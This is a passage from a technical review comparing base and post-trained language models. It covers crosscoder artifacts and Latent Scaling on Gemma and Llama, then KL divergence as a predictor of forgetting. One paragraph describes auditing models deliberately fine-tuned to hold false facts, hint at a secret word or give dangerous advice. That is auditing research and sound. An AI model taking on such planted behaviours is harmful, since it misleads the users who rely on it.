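If an autoencoder trained on the base model also reconstructs the tuned model well, that is better evidence against large additions than against removal. If post-training deleted a concept, the autoencoder would leave that feature inactive, and its reconstruction would not get worse. Applying an autoencoder trained on the tuned model to the base model is a more relevant test of removal. This also worked well in the earlier experiments on Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-0.5B, but average reconstruction error would hardly change if a few rare features were missing. Transfer failed in the first-generation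 Gemma 2B, where post-training had made unusually large changes to the weights.

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that crosscoders become more useful than transferred autoencoders when fine-tuning uses a larger share of total compute, as it may in recent reasoning models. But a base autoencoder allows a simple check for removed features that reconstruction scores don't provide. Researchers could collect text that strongly activates each feature in the base model, run the tuned model on the same text, and look for features that never activate. The features for smartphone-assistant dialogues would be a good place to start.

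## Testing whether model-specific features are real in Gemma 2

Outside researchers cannot read Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, so Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) repeated Anthropic's comparison on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with a base and a tuned version. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, they trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features at the middle layer and again found shared, base-only and tuned-only groups, with about 60 base-only and 225 tuned-only features. They looked at only a handful. One base-only feature seemed to activate when an assistant starts to answer an instruction, and they wondered whether fine-tuning has to delete and replace outdated representations of this kind.

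That interpretation assumes that a feature with an output vector near zero in one model is absent from that model. Minder and colleagues tested this assumption on the same two models. They trained two crosscoders, each with 73,728 features, on activations from layer 13 of 26. One uses an L1 sparsity penalty, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet study. The other uses BatchTopK, a different way of keeping most features inactive. Both use about 100 features per token.

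In this study, a feature is tuned-only if its base vector is at most 20% as long as its tuned vector, and base-only in the reverse case. It is shared if the shorter vector is at least 80% as long as the longer one.

| Group | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Tuned-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| In between | 15,546 | 11,216 |

Both crosscoders analysed the same models at the same layer, so much of the difference between the columns must come from the method. Post-training might have removed more than a thousand concepts from this layer if the L1 results are correct, but it would have removed almost none if the BatchTopK results are correct.

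### How a shared concept can look exclusive

Minder and colleagues identified two faults in the L1 penalty that can make a concept look exclusive to one model when both models have it. They call the first Complete Shrinkage. The penalty increases with the length of each output vector, so shortening a vector can lower the total loss even when it makes the reconstruction worse. If the concept is weaker in one model, that model's vector can shrink to zero.

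Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length c to one model's activations whenever it is present. With a feature activation of 1, the crosscoder chooses the length w that minimises

(c − w)² + λ · w,

which gives w = c − λ/2, or zero if c is below λ/2. Let λ be 0.4. A concept with length 1 in the tuned model and 0.2 in the base model then gets vectors of length 0.8 and 0. It looks tuned-only although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength. Shrinkage can mislead even when it is incomplete. If the base model has the concept at a length of 0.3, its vector has length 0.1, which is an eighth of the tuned vector's length and still short enough to count as tuned-only.

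Gemma's tuned model has larger activations than its base model, including for concepts they share. Shrinkage should therefore erase base vectors more often than tuned ones, which may partly explain why the L1 crosscoder found more than twice as many tuned-only features as base-only ones.

The second fault, Latent Decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one base-only and one tuned-only feature. The previous section gave this as a possible explanation for the symmetry in Anthropic's counts, in cases where the two models use a concept on mostly different tokens. Minder and colleagues show that the L1 penalty doesn't discourage the split even on tokens where both models use the concept. A shared feature with an activation of 1 and two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two exclusive features have a combined penalty of 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1),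 also 2. The reconstruction is the same too, so the loss doesn't favour the shared feature.

They found 109 such pairs in Gemma, where a tuned-only feature's vector and a base-only feature's vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts, and in some they were almost never strongly active together. For these pairs, post-training changed when the model uses a concept but not the concept's direction.

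At most 109 of the 1,437 base-only features (7.6%) are each half of a concept that the crosscoder split into two near-identical features, so this kind of splitting explains only a small part of the base-only group. The others may still be present in the tuned model, because the crosscoder can also rebuild a concept from several features that each point in a somewhat different direction.

### Fitting a feature to the other model

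Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling to check each feature directly. For each tuned-only feature, they measure how much of its tuned output vector they must add to best reproduce the base model's activations. If the base model lacks the concept, this amount should be close to zero.

Let f(t) be the feature's activation on token t, d_T its tuned output vector and a_B(t) the base model's activation vector. The method finds the number β that minimises

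Σ ‖ β · f(t) · d_T − a_B(t) ‖²,

where the sum runs over tokens. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and the solution is

β_B = Σ f(t) · ( d_T · a_B(t) ) / ( ‖d_T‖² · Σ f(t)² ).

The term d_T · a_B(t) measures how far the base model's activations point along the feature's vector. If this value is large whenever the feature is active, β_B is large. In a simplified case where the feature is either on or off and the concept has the same strength α whenever it is present, β_B equals α times the fraction of the feature's active tokens on which the base model represents the concept.

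The same calculation with the tuned model's activations gives β_T, and the test result is the ratio

ν = β_B / β_T.

A value near 0 means the concept is specific to the tuned model, and a value near 1 means both models have it about equally. A feature that really is specific to the tuned model can still score somewhat above 0, because features overlap and its vector may point partly in the direction of another concept in the base model.

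To tell the two faults apart, the researchers split the base model's activations into the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, then computed a reconstruction ratio for the first and an error ratio for the second. In Complete Shrinkage, the concept is in the part the crosscoder misses, so the error ratio is high. In Latent Decoupling, other features reconstruct the concept, so the reconstruction ratio is high. The researchers counted a feature as specific to the tuned model if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5.

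### Two thirds of the tuned-only features

The researchers judged 2,132 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 tuned-only features (67%) to be false, using a cut-off of 0.6. They ran the same comparison on four other pairs of models. Two pairs were the base and chat versions of Llama models, the third was Gemma's chat model and a version of it fine-tuned on medical text, and the fourth was a reasoning model before and after a long additional run of reinforcement learning.

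| Models compared | L1: tuned-only | L1: judged false | BatchTopK: tuned-only | BatchTopK: judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical fine-tuning | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

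Between 49.5% and 98.3% of the L1 features were false, with the highest rates where training had been narrow. The BatchTopK crosscoder's lack of false features in the last two rows is little evidence of accuracy, because it put no features in the tuned-only group. Its result for reinforcement learning fits the evidence from weights, where this kind of training made comparatively small changes, but the crosscoder may also have been too insensitive to detect any tuned-only features.

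The share of false features depends heavily on the threshold. When the researchers counted features with both ratios below a given threshold, the L1 crosscoder had 13 at 0.2, 201 at 0.4, 982 at 0.6 and 2,970 at 0.8. These counts show no gap that would separate real features from false ones, and many features represent concepts that are weaker in the base model but not absent. The comparison between the crosscoders depends less on the threshold, since BatchTopK had more model-specific features at every threshold, with 301 at 0.2 and 2,035 at 0.6.

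Minder and colleagues also applied the test to the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had released. By the newer definition, it has 265 tuned-only and 98 base-only features. About 18% of the tuned-only features had reconstruction ratios within the middle 95% of those for shared features, and the error ratios were even higher than in the new L1 crosscoder. So the artifacts occur in more than one team's training run. Some features in the older crosscoder still clearly passed the test.

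Interpretability tests give partly independent support. The researchers had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted which passages activate it. Descriptions of the L1 features with the worst ratios were much less predictive than descriptions of those with the best. This may explain some of the uninterpretable exclusive features in Claude 3 Sonnet, although nobody has published Latent Scaling results for that crosscoder.

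### What BatchTopK changes

BatchTopK drops the penalty on vector length. For a batch of n tokens, it multiplies each feature's activation by the sum of its two vectors' lengths, keeps the n × k largest results and sets the rest to zero. With k at 100, each token has 100 active features on average, but complicated tokens can have more than simple ones.

BatchTopK does not penalize length, so nothing in training pushes the crosscoder to shrink a base vector that still improves the reconstruction. This removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage. The limit on active features also discourages splitting. In the earlier example, a concept is active on 100 tokens in each model, with only 20 tokens in common. The clearest description would use three features, one for the 20 common tokens and one for the 80 remaining tokens in each model. The L1 penalty for this description is 20 × 2 + 80 + 80 = 200,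 the same as for two exclusive features active on 100 tokens each. BatchTopK limits the number of activations instead. The three features need 20 + 80 + 80 = 180 activations and the two exclusive features need 200, so the three-feature description leaves 20 activations free for other concepts.

This advantage is limited because the third feature uses an extra place in the dictionary. BatchTopK still favours shared features because they lower the error in both models at once. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by choosing the active features separately for each model. That produced more tuned-only features, but more of them were split concepts, and the number that passed Latent Scaling did not rise.

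The same bias could hide removals. Suppose post-training replaces the base model's representation of the start of a chatbot's answer with a different one. An ideal crosscoder would learn a base-only feature and a tuned-only feature, both active on the same tokens. A BatchTopK crosscoder can use one fewer activation by merging them into a single feature with a different vector in each model, whereas merging doesn't reduce the L1 penalty. If the two vectors are about equally long, the merged feature counts as shared.

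There is a hint of merging in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Only 61% of its shared features have base and tuned vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. A similarity of 0.8 would still be high for vectors with 2,304 entries, so many of the remaining 39% may reasonably count as shared. But the fall from 1,437 base-only features to 5 could be partly a correction and partly a loss of detail. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a standard crosscoder trained on two small, separately trained models classed many features as shared although their two vectors had almost nothing in common.

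The tuned-only features that BatchTopK finds are easier to trust. One activates on requests for harmful instructions, another on stereotypes about groups of people, and a third when the user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. The researchers added each of the first two to the tuned model's activations on the question "How do I make cheese?" Both times the model began by refusing, citing safety in one case and harmful stereotypes in the other, but then talked about making cheese anyway.

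### Turning base activations into tuned ones

Latent Scaling shows whether a feature is specific to one model, but not whether it affects behaviour. To test this, the researchers built a hybrid. They ran the base model up to layer 13, added a chosen set S of features and passed the result through the remaining layers of the tuned model. The activation at layer 13 is

h(t) = a_B(t) + Σ f_j(t) · d_j,T,

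where the sum runs over the features in S. They then measured KL(hybrid‖tuned), averaged over the tokens of 512 responses that the tuned model had written to users' requests. With no features added, this is the gap to close. The better a set of features captures what post-training changed at this layer, the more the gap should shrink.

The gap was more than three times larger on the first nine tokens measured than over full responses. (The measurements excluded the first token of each response.) This fits earlier work that found base and chat models differ most at the start of an answer. Once the chat model has written an opening such as a refusal, a base model reading the same text can often predict how it continues.

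Using the whole crosscoder cut the gap by 59% over full responses and by 78% on the first nine tokens. The results were almost identical for L1 and BatchTopK, so the two methods capture about the same amount of the behavioural difference and vary only in which features account for it.

To see whether relative norm finds the important features, the researchers took the 3,176 most tuned-specific features from each crosscoder and split each set in half by rank. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half cut the gap on the first nine tokens by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. When they ranked the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's.

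This is the best evidence that the L1 crosscoder's relative norms are misleading, because the test uses the model's outputs and doesn't depend on a choice of cut-off. It also supports using Latent Scaling to repair existing L1 crosscoders. The BatchTopK result is less directly about exclusive features than it may seem. Only 134 of its 3,176 features meet the definition of tuned-only, so the base model shares most of the 1,588 in the top half to some degree.

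Chat models receive conversations with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and 40% of BatchTopK's tuned-only features activate mostly on these markers. Replacing the base model's activations with the tuned model's on the markers alone closed about as much of the gap as the best half of the features did. So in Gemma, much of the difference between base and chat behaviour depends on the activations at a small number of tokens.

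Gemma's official turn markers complicate the search for concepts lost in post-training. Kissane and colleagues labelled the turns "User" and "Assistant" instead, because the official markers often break the base model. A base-only feature that activates on the official markers could reflect the base model's response to an unfamiliar format rather than an ability that post-training removed.

### What the crosscoder missed

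The crosscoder misses some of the difference between the two models, and the part it misses affects behaviour. The researchers repeated the patching experiment using only this missed part, called the reconstruction error. Over full responses, the error cut the KL gap slightly more than the features did, though both reductions were about 60% (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*). On the first nine tokens, the error did worse than the features by a factor of more than two.

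The two percentages add up to more than 100 because KL divergence is not proportional to the difference in activations. For small differences, it grows roughly with the square of the difference. Suppose features and error each supplied half of the shift, in exactly the same direction. Either one alone would halve the distance, which would cut the KL divergence to a quarter and appear to close 75% of the gap. By the same rule, closing 59% of the gap leaves about 64% of the distance, since the square root of 0.41 is 0.64. The differences between a base and a chat model may be too large for the rule to hold closely, but it shows why a large cut in KL divergence can come with a modest improvement in the match between activations.

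The error is a serious gap for a study of removal, because a concept that post-training deleted could be in the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, where no analysis of its features would find it.

Dumas and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations, a_T − a_B, so that its features would not represent what the models have in common. In the same patching experiment, its reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap, while its reconstruction error closed only 30%. A much smaller version with 2,304 features still closed 82%. They suggest that some of the difference between the activations is noise that doesn't affect behaviour, and that this autoencoder ignores it.

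This kind of autoencoder should in principle detect losses too. If the base model has a concept with vector d and the tuned model lacks it, the difference contains −d whenever the concept would have been active. But the difference alone doesn't show whether post-training removed that concept or added a new one pointing the opposite way. To find out, researchers would have to look at how each model's activations project onto d.

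Analyzing only layer 13 also misses changes in other layers. Dumas and colleagues gradually replaced the layers of Gemma's base model with layers from its chat model and asked the resulting model who had trained it. With few layers replaced, its answers named OpenAI and ChatGPT. They identified it as Google's Gemma only once the replacement had reached layers 20–25.

### Turning the test round

Minder and colleagues concentrated on what the tuned model had gained, and they state as a limitation that they left the base-only and shared features relatively unexplored. Their experiments show that most of the concepts the L1 crosscoder labeled as new were not new, but they do not test the 1,437 it labeled as lost. Both faults can affect those labels too, so they deserve the same suspicion.

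Latent Scaling can be turned round to test them. This is an extension of the method and not a result from the paper. Take a base-only feature with the base output vector d_B and fit it to the tuned model's activations:

β_T = Σ f(t) · ( d_B · a_T(t) ) / ( ‖d_B‖² · Σ f(t)² ).

The next step is to divide by β_B, the result of fitting the same vector to the base model's activations. A ratio near 0 would mean the concept has disappeared from the tuned model on these tokens, and a ratio near 1 would mean it is as strong as in the base model.

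For example, suppose a base-only feature has activations of 2 and 1 on two inputs, and that d_B has length 1. The base model's activations have projections of 2 and 1 onto this vector, and the tuned model's have projections of 1.6 and 0.9. Then

β_B = (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (2² + 1²) = 1

β_T = (2 × 1.6 + 1 × 0.9) / (2² + 1²) = 0.82.

The ratio of 0.82 means the concept is still present in the tuned model at about four fifths of its former strength, even if the crosscoder gave the feature a tuned output vector of zero. Splitting the tuned model's activations into the part the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed would then show which fault was responsible.

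The ratio would need calibrating, most naturally against the range of ratios for features that both models clearly share. Gemma's tuned model has larger activations, so an unchanged concept might score above 1, and 0.82 would then be a somewhat larger loss than it appears.

A high ratio can also be misleading, because the formula doesn't correct for a constant offset. Suppose post-training added the same vector to every activation, so that the projection onto d_B was 1 for every input. On the two inputs above, β_T would be (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 5 = 0.6, even though the projection no longer carried any information about the concept. Subtracting the average projection on tokens where the feature is inactive would correct this and bring the ratio down to 0.

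A low ratio does not by itself show that post-training removed a feature, because the ratio covers only tokens on which the feature is active. More than half of the 109 twin pairs were active mainly in different contexts. For such a pair, the ratio could be near 0 on the base-only feature's tokens even though the tuned model represents the same concept, in the same direction, in other contexts. Researchers should therefore look for a matching tuned-only vector before they count a base-only feature as lost. Neither the ratio nor this search would detect a concept that the tuned model had moved to a new direction.

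The patching experiment can be reversed as well, by adding base-only features to the tuned model's activations:

h(t) = a_T(t) + Σ f_j(t) · d_j,B.

If the base model's later layers then produce outputs closer to the base model's own, the added features account for some of what the tuned model lacks at layer 13. Like steering, running the same activations through the tuned model's later layers would test whether those layers can still use the signal. The original experiment used responses written by the tuned model, which seldom contain the behaviours that post-training discouraged. Continuations written by the base model would give the lost features more chances to be active.

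Researchers could also do this without a crosscoder by training an autoencoder on the base model alone and computing the reversed ratio for each of its features. That would avoid the crosscoder's bias toward shared features, and the list of concepts would not depend on the tuned model. Dumas and colleagues tried Latent Scaling with a base-model autoencoder, but they were looking for features specific to the chat model and could not interpret the ones they found. Base-model features that have faded in the tuned model are a more natural target for this approach.

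### Delta-Crosscoder and dedicated features

Two refinements from 2026 try to make crosscoders more sensitive to differences. Delta-Crosscoder, from Kassem and colleagues, keeps BatchTopK and adds a term to the loss for the difference between the models:

‖ ( a_T − a_B ) − Σ f_j · ( d_j,T − d_j,B ) ‖².

The sum leaves out the fifth of the dictionary set aside for shared structure, so the other features have to explain the difference. To make differences easier to find, the researchers also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then ran both models on all the answers.

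The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models, each fine-tuned to learn one narrow behaviour. One had learned false facts about baking a cake, another gave hints about the word "gold" without revealing it, and several gave dangerous financial or medical advice. For each model, the researchers took the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model and checked whether steering with them changed the behaviour and whether the texts that activated them most strongly fitted it. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that passed these checks for all ten models, while the best older crosscoder, which used designated shared features, succeeded on six.

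This is a clear improvement in finding known behaviours. Kassem and colleagues also describe it as a false-positive rate of zero, but they count a method's failure to find any working feature as a false positive, so the figure is a miss rate. They tested for false positives more directly by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared features all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal, so the method evidently doesn't find false differences between identical models. This test doesn't cover the harder case, in which two models really differ and the crosscoder mislabels a concept that they share.

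In most of the steering experiments, adding a tuned-only feature to the starting model produced the new behaviour there too, so calling these features "exclusive" can be misleading. In one case, the starting model had correctly rejected baking a cake at 450°F but endorsed it after the feature was added. Its later layers could already use the signal, and fine-tuning had mainly made the signal appear. If the same holds in reverse, a tuned model may still be able to use many signals that it no longer produces.

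The researchers used Delta-Crosscoder to measure only what tuning added, because they selected and tested features from the tuned side alone. The method could also be used to look for what tuning removed. A lost concept has a base vector and no tuned vector, so it contributes −d_B to the predicted difference and lowers the new term in the training loss just as a gained concept does. The answers written by the starting model also provide text in which lost behaviours could appear. Researchers could therefore examine the features most specific to the starting model without retraining anything. They would not yet know how far to trust those features, since each test model had learned something new and none had a known loss to find. The starting models were also already tuned for chat or instructions, so the results provide little evidence about what happens to a base model.

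Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoders reserve some features for each model, so the design treats both models equally. If one of them is a base model, its reserved features are candidates for what post-training may have removed. So far, the researchers have used the method on models with different architectures, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A feature exclusive to one of these models is a difference between two developers' models and isn't evidence that training removed anything.

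A comparison of base and tuned models that used this design would need the reversed Latent Scaling test. The crosscoder never allows a feature reserved for the base model to have a tuned vector, so the feature's relative norm can't show whether the tuned model has the concept. In the toy model, the method's extra false positives included shared concepts that it had assigned to only one of the two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the trade-off because such a false positive takes up some of a safety auditor's time, but it would make a count of removed concepts wrong.

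They did devise a check that could help, using a linear map trained to convert one model's activations to the other's. They translated an exclusive feature's vector with this map and steered each model with its own version of the feature. A language model then rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. Effects failed to transfer more often for dedicated features than for the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder. If the two models were a base model and a tuned model, a base-only feature that had the same effect in both would be a candidate for suppression, because the tuned model could still respond to it. A failure to transfer would be consistent with either removal or a poor translation.

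Repeating the training helps guard against features that appear by chance. According to Anthropic, the feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in five out of five runs, and one for American exceptionalism appeared in four out of five. But repetition can't expose a systematic fault, because an L1 crosscoder would shrink the same weak vectors to zero every time.

The most useful next step would be to build a set of test models with known losses, to match the ten with known gains. The small grammar models that Luo and colleagues fine-tuned would be a good start, because suppression and loss happen at different times in them. A method that measures loss should report little change when suppression happens and a clear change when loss does.

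## KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Searching two models for lost features is slow, and the dictionaries used to find them contain errors. Measuring the KL divergence between the models' outputs is much easier. If a small KL divergence reliably meant that a model had lost little, researchers could often skip the internal comparison. The best evidence for this link comes from research on forgetting, which here means a measured drop in performance on earlier tasks, whatever its internal cause.

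In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot, to pick up a can in a simulator. They trained some models with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning, trying many hyperparameter settings. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They measured forgetting in the language models with six benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, instruction following and coding, and in the robot model by testing whether it could still open and close drawers.

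Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but only with substantial forgetting, especially in mathematics. In the chemistry task, supervised fine-tuning had the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The researchers then measured KL(start‖tuned), where "start" is the model before this round of training. The paper calls it the base model, but Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct had already gone through post-training, so the results concern a later stage than the initial post-training of a base model. In the language models, a quadratic function of KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.71). This is impressive because the researchers measured KL only on prompts from the new task, not on the benchmarks that showed the forgetting.

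### The oracle experiment

Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and has to output any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on this task and on classifying types of clothing, then trained it further on parity alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

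One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labelled even digits 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5. Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer with the right parity. When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL divergence, all the methods followed the same curve, with an R² of 0.96.

Two equally accurate networks can be at very different distances from the starting network. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the starting network gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. After training on the label 0, a network might give 0.986 to 0, 0.001 to each other even digit and 0.002 to each odd digit. Then

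KL(start‖tuned) = 0.18 · ln(0.18 / 0.986) + 0.72 · ln(0.18 / 0.001) + 0.10 · ln(0.02 / 0.002) ≈ 3.66 nats.

A network that gives 0.198 to each even digit and 0.002 to each odd digit is also right 99% of the time, but its divergence is much smaller:

KL(start‖tuned) = 0.90 · ln(0.18 / 0.198) + 0.10 · ln(0.02 / 0.002) ≈ 0.14 nats.

For the oracle experiment, the researchers calculated the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the starting network's output on each image by setting the probabilities of wrong digits to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one. They drew training labels from this distribution and used supervised fine-tuning. The resulting networks forgot less than those trained with reinforcement learning. In a separate test, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as the reinforcement learning itself.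 So forgetting in the toy task depends on the output distribution the network learns, rather than on any special protective effect of reinforcement learning.

The oracle experiment is the best evidence that KL divergence is more than a by-product of the training method. It doesn't prove that KL divergence causes forgetting, because labels close to the network's existing outputs probably also require smaller changes inside the network.

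### Rival predictors

To test other explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to several measures of change in the toy task.

| Measure of change | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| KL(start‖tuned) | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned‖start) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
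| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |

L1 distance adds up absolute differences, L2 distance is the square root of the summed squares, and total variation is half the L1 distance between two probability distributions. The Fisher-weighted measure counts a weight more heavily if the outputs on the old task are sensitive to it, but it still scored far below KL divergence. The paper gives no score for the sparsity of updates, which disappeared in 32-bit training, or for their rank, which was full for every method.

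The activation results are the most relevant to removal. Activations changed during training, but how that change related to forgetting differed between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Internal changes may still matter, because a raw distance gives every direction equal weight, so a harmless rotation of a layer can count for more than the loss of one important feature. The comparison shows that KL divergence predicts forgetting better than crude measures of internal change, at least in a small network. The paper gives no equivalent table of scores for the language models.

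### Why on-policy training stays close

Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers it has just generated. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task to test whether reinforcement learning keeps the KL divergence small because it is on-policy or because it penalises wrong answers. Both on-policy methods stayed close to the starting model and forgot little, even though one of them ignored wrong answers. The two methods that used fixed answers from elsewhere moved further from the starting model and forgot more, even though one of them penalised wrong answers.

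A short derivation shows why on-policy training has this effect. Let p be the model's distribution over answers to a prompt and S the set of correct answers. For any distribution q that gives only correct answers,

KL(q‖p) = KL( q ‖ p(·|S) ) − ln p(S).

The second term does not depend on q. The first is zero when q equals p(·|S), which is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest rescaled. Sampling from the model and keeping only the correct answers therefore produces the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the model's own. Policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, repeatedly moves the model towards such a distribution. Supervised fine-tuning instead moves it towards whatever answers the dataset contains, even if the model already produced equally good ones.

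Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct model with the smallest KL(tuned‖start). The proof assumes that answers are either right or wrong. It also assumes that the set of available models has a convenient mathematical shape, an assumption that generally fails for neural networks. The KL direction in the proof is the opposite of the one that best predicted forgetting.

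The formula also shows when on-policy training can't keep a model close to its starting point. If the starting model gives an acceptable answer 25% of the time, it has to move by at least ln 4, or about 1.4 nats per response. If it does so only 1% of the time, the minimum is about 4.6 nats. A base model that nearly always continues a question with web-page filler therefore has to change a lot to become an assistant, even if training makes the smallest change possible.

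### A weaker relation in other models

Evidence from other models is less clear. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They measured forgetting on the other tasks and on additional mathematics and safety tests. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

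However, the correlation between KL(start‖tuned) and forgetting across models, methods and tasks was only 0.52. The table shows the results for two small models. One supervised method used correct answers from the starting model, and the other used those from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Forgetting is the average drop in percentage points, so a negative value is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Own answers: KL | Own answers: forgetting | Larger model's answers: KL | Larger model's answers: forgetting | Reinforcement learning: KL | Reinforcement learning: forgetting |
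|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

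A correlation of 0.52 means a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation. This isn't directly comparable with the R² of 0.71 in *RL's Razor*, which comes from fitting a curve. Some KL values are far too large to be averages per token, so they are presumably totals for whole responses, which would make them larger for tasks with long answers. Llama's reinforcement learning run on Countdown has a KL divergence of 70.6 and no forgetting, but when Qwen trained on its own answers to MMLU questions, it lost an average of 14 points on the other tasks with a KL divergence of only 3.0.

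Comparing models within a row is fairer, because the starting model and task are the same. Reinforcement learning has the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting in every row. But of the two supervised models, the one with the larger KL divergence forgot less in four of the six rows. Some of these differences are small, and Chen and colleagues estimated KL from only 100 examples. Still, KL divergence separates reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning much better than it ranks the two supervised models. If the same is true of the language models in *RL's Razor*, part of the R² of 0.71 may come from the gap between two clusters of models.

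Other studies from 2026 mostly support some relation between KL divergence and forgetting. *TMS* (2026) reports that forgetting rises steadily with KL divergence on new-task prompts across several training methods. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) finds that safety and helpfulness scores fall as the divergence per token grows during later fine-tuning. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the relation in its theory, so its conclusions about forgetting depend on a pattern that Chen and colleagues could only partly reproduce.

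*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment that measured drift with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares samples from two distributions. Two training runs had almost identical drift, at 0.01093 and 0.01092, but retention ratios of 0.83 and 0.95. The result does not refute the relation between KL divergence and forgetting, because it used a different measure, but it shows that a single distance can miss differences in forgetting.

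### Varying the KL penalty

Chen and colleagues trained models with a KL penalty (coefficient β of 0.05) and without one, and found a similar balance between learning and forgetting in all cases except the Llama models on IFEval. They conclude that on-policy data, rather than the penalty, explains why reinforcement learning causes so little forgetting. This agrees with *RL's Razor*, where reinforcement learning stayed close to the base model without a penalty. If staying close prevents forgetting, a penalty should help, but it may add little when training already stays close.

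Training on the model's own answers can still cause forgetting if those answers become outdated. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from the starting model caused substantial forgetting, as the table shows. When Chen and colleagues instead generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, there was little or no forgetting.

A KL penalty seems to help little in supervised fine-tuning either. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained instruction-tuned models on new documents. The models lost roughly as much ability in instruction following, mathematics and coding with a KL penalty as with ordinary fine-tuning.

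Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, blame the choice of prompts, because the penalty doesn't cover earlier tasks. They prove that the drop in expected reward on an earlier task is at most

B · √( (H/2) · KL(old‖new) ),

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and the KL divergence is an average per token on prompts and responses from the earlier task. This is a real guarantee, but a loose one. With a reward between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 500 tokens, limiting the drop to 10 percentage points requires a KL divergence of at most 0.00004 nats per token. At 0.01 nats, the formula allows a drop of 158 points, which is no limit at all.

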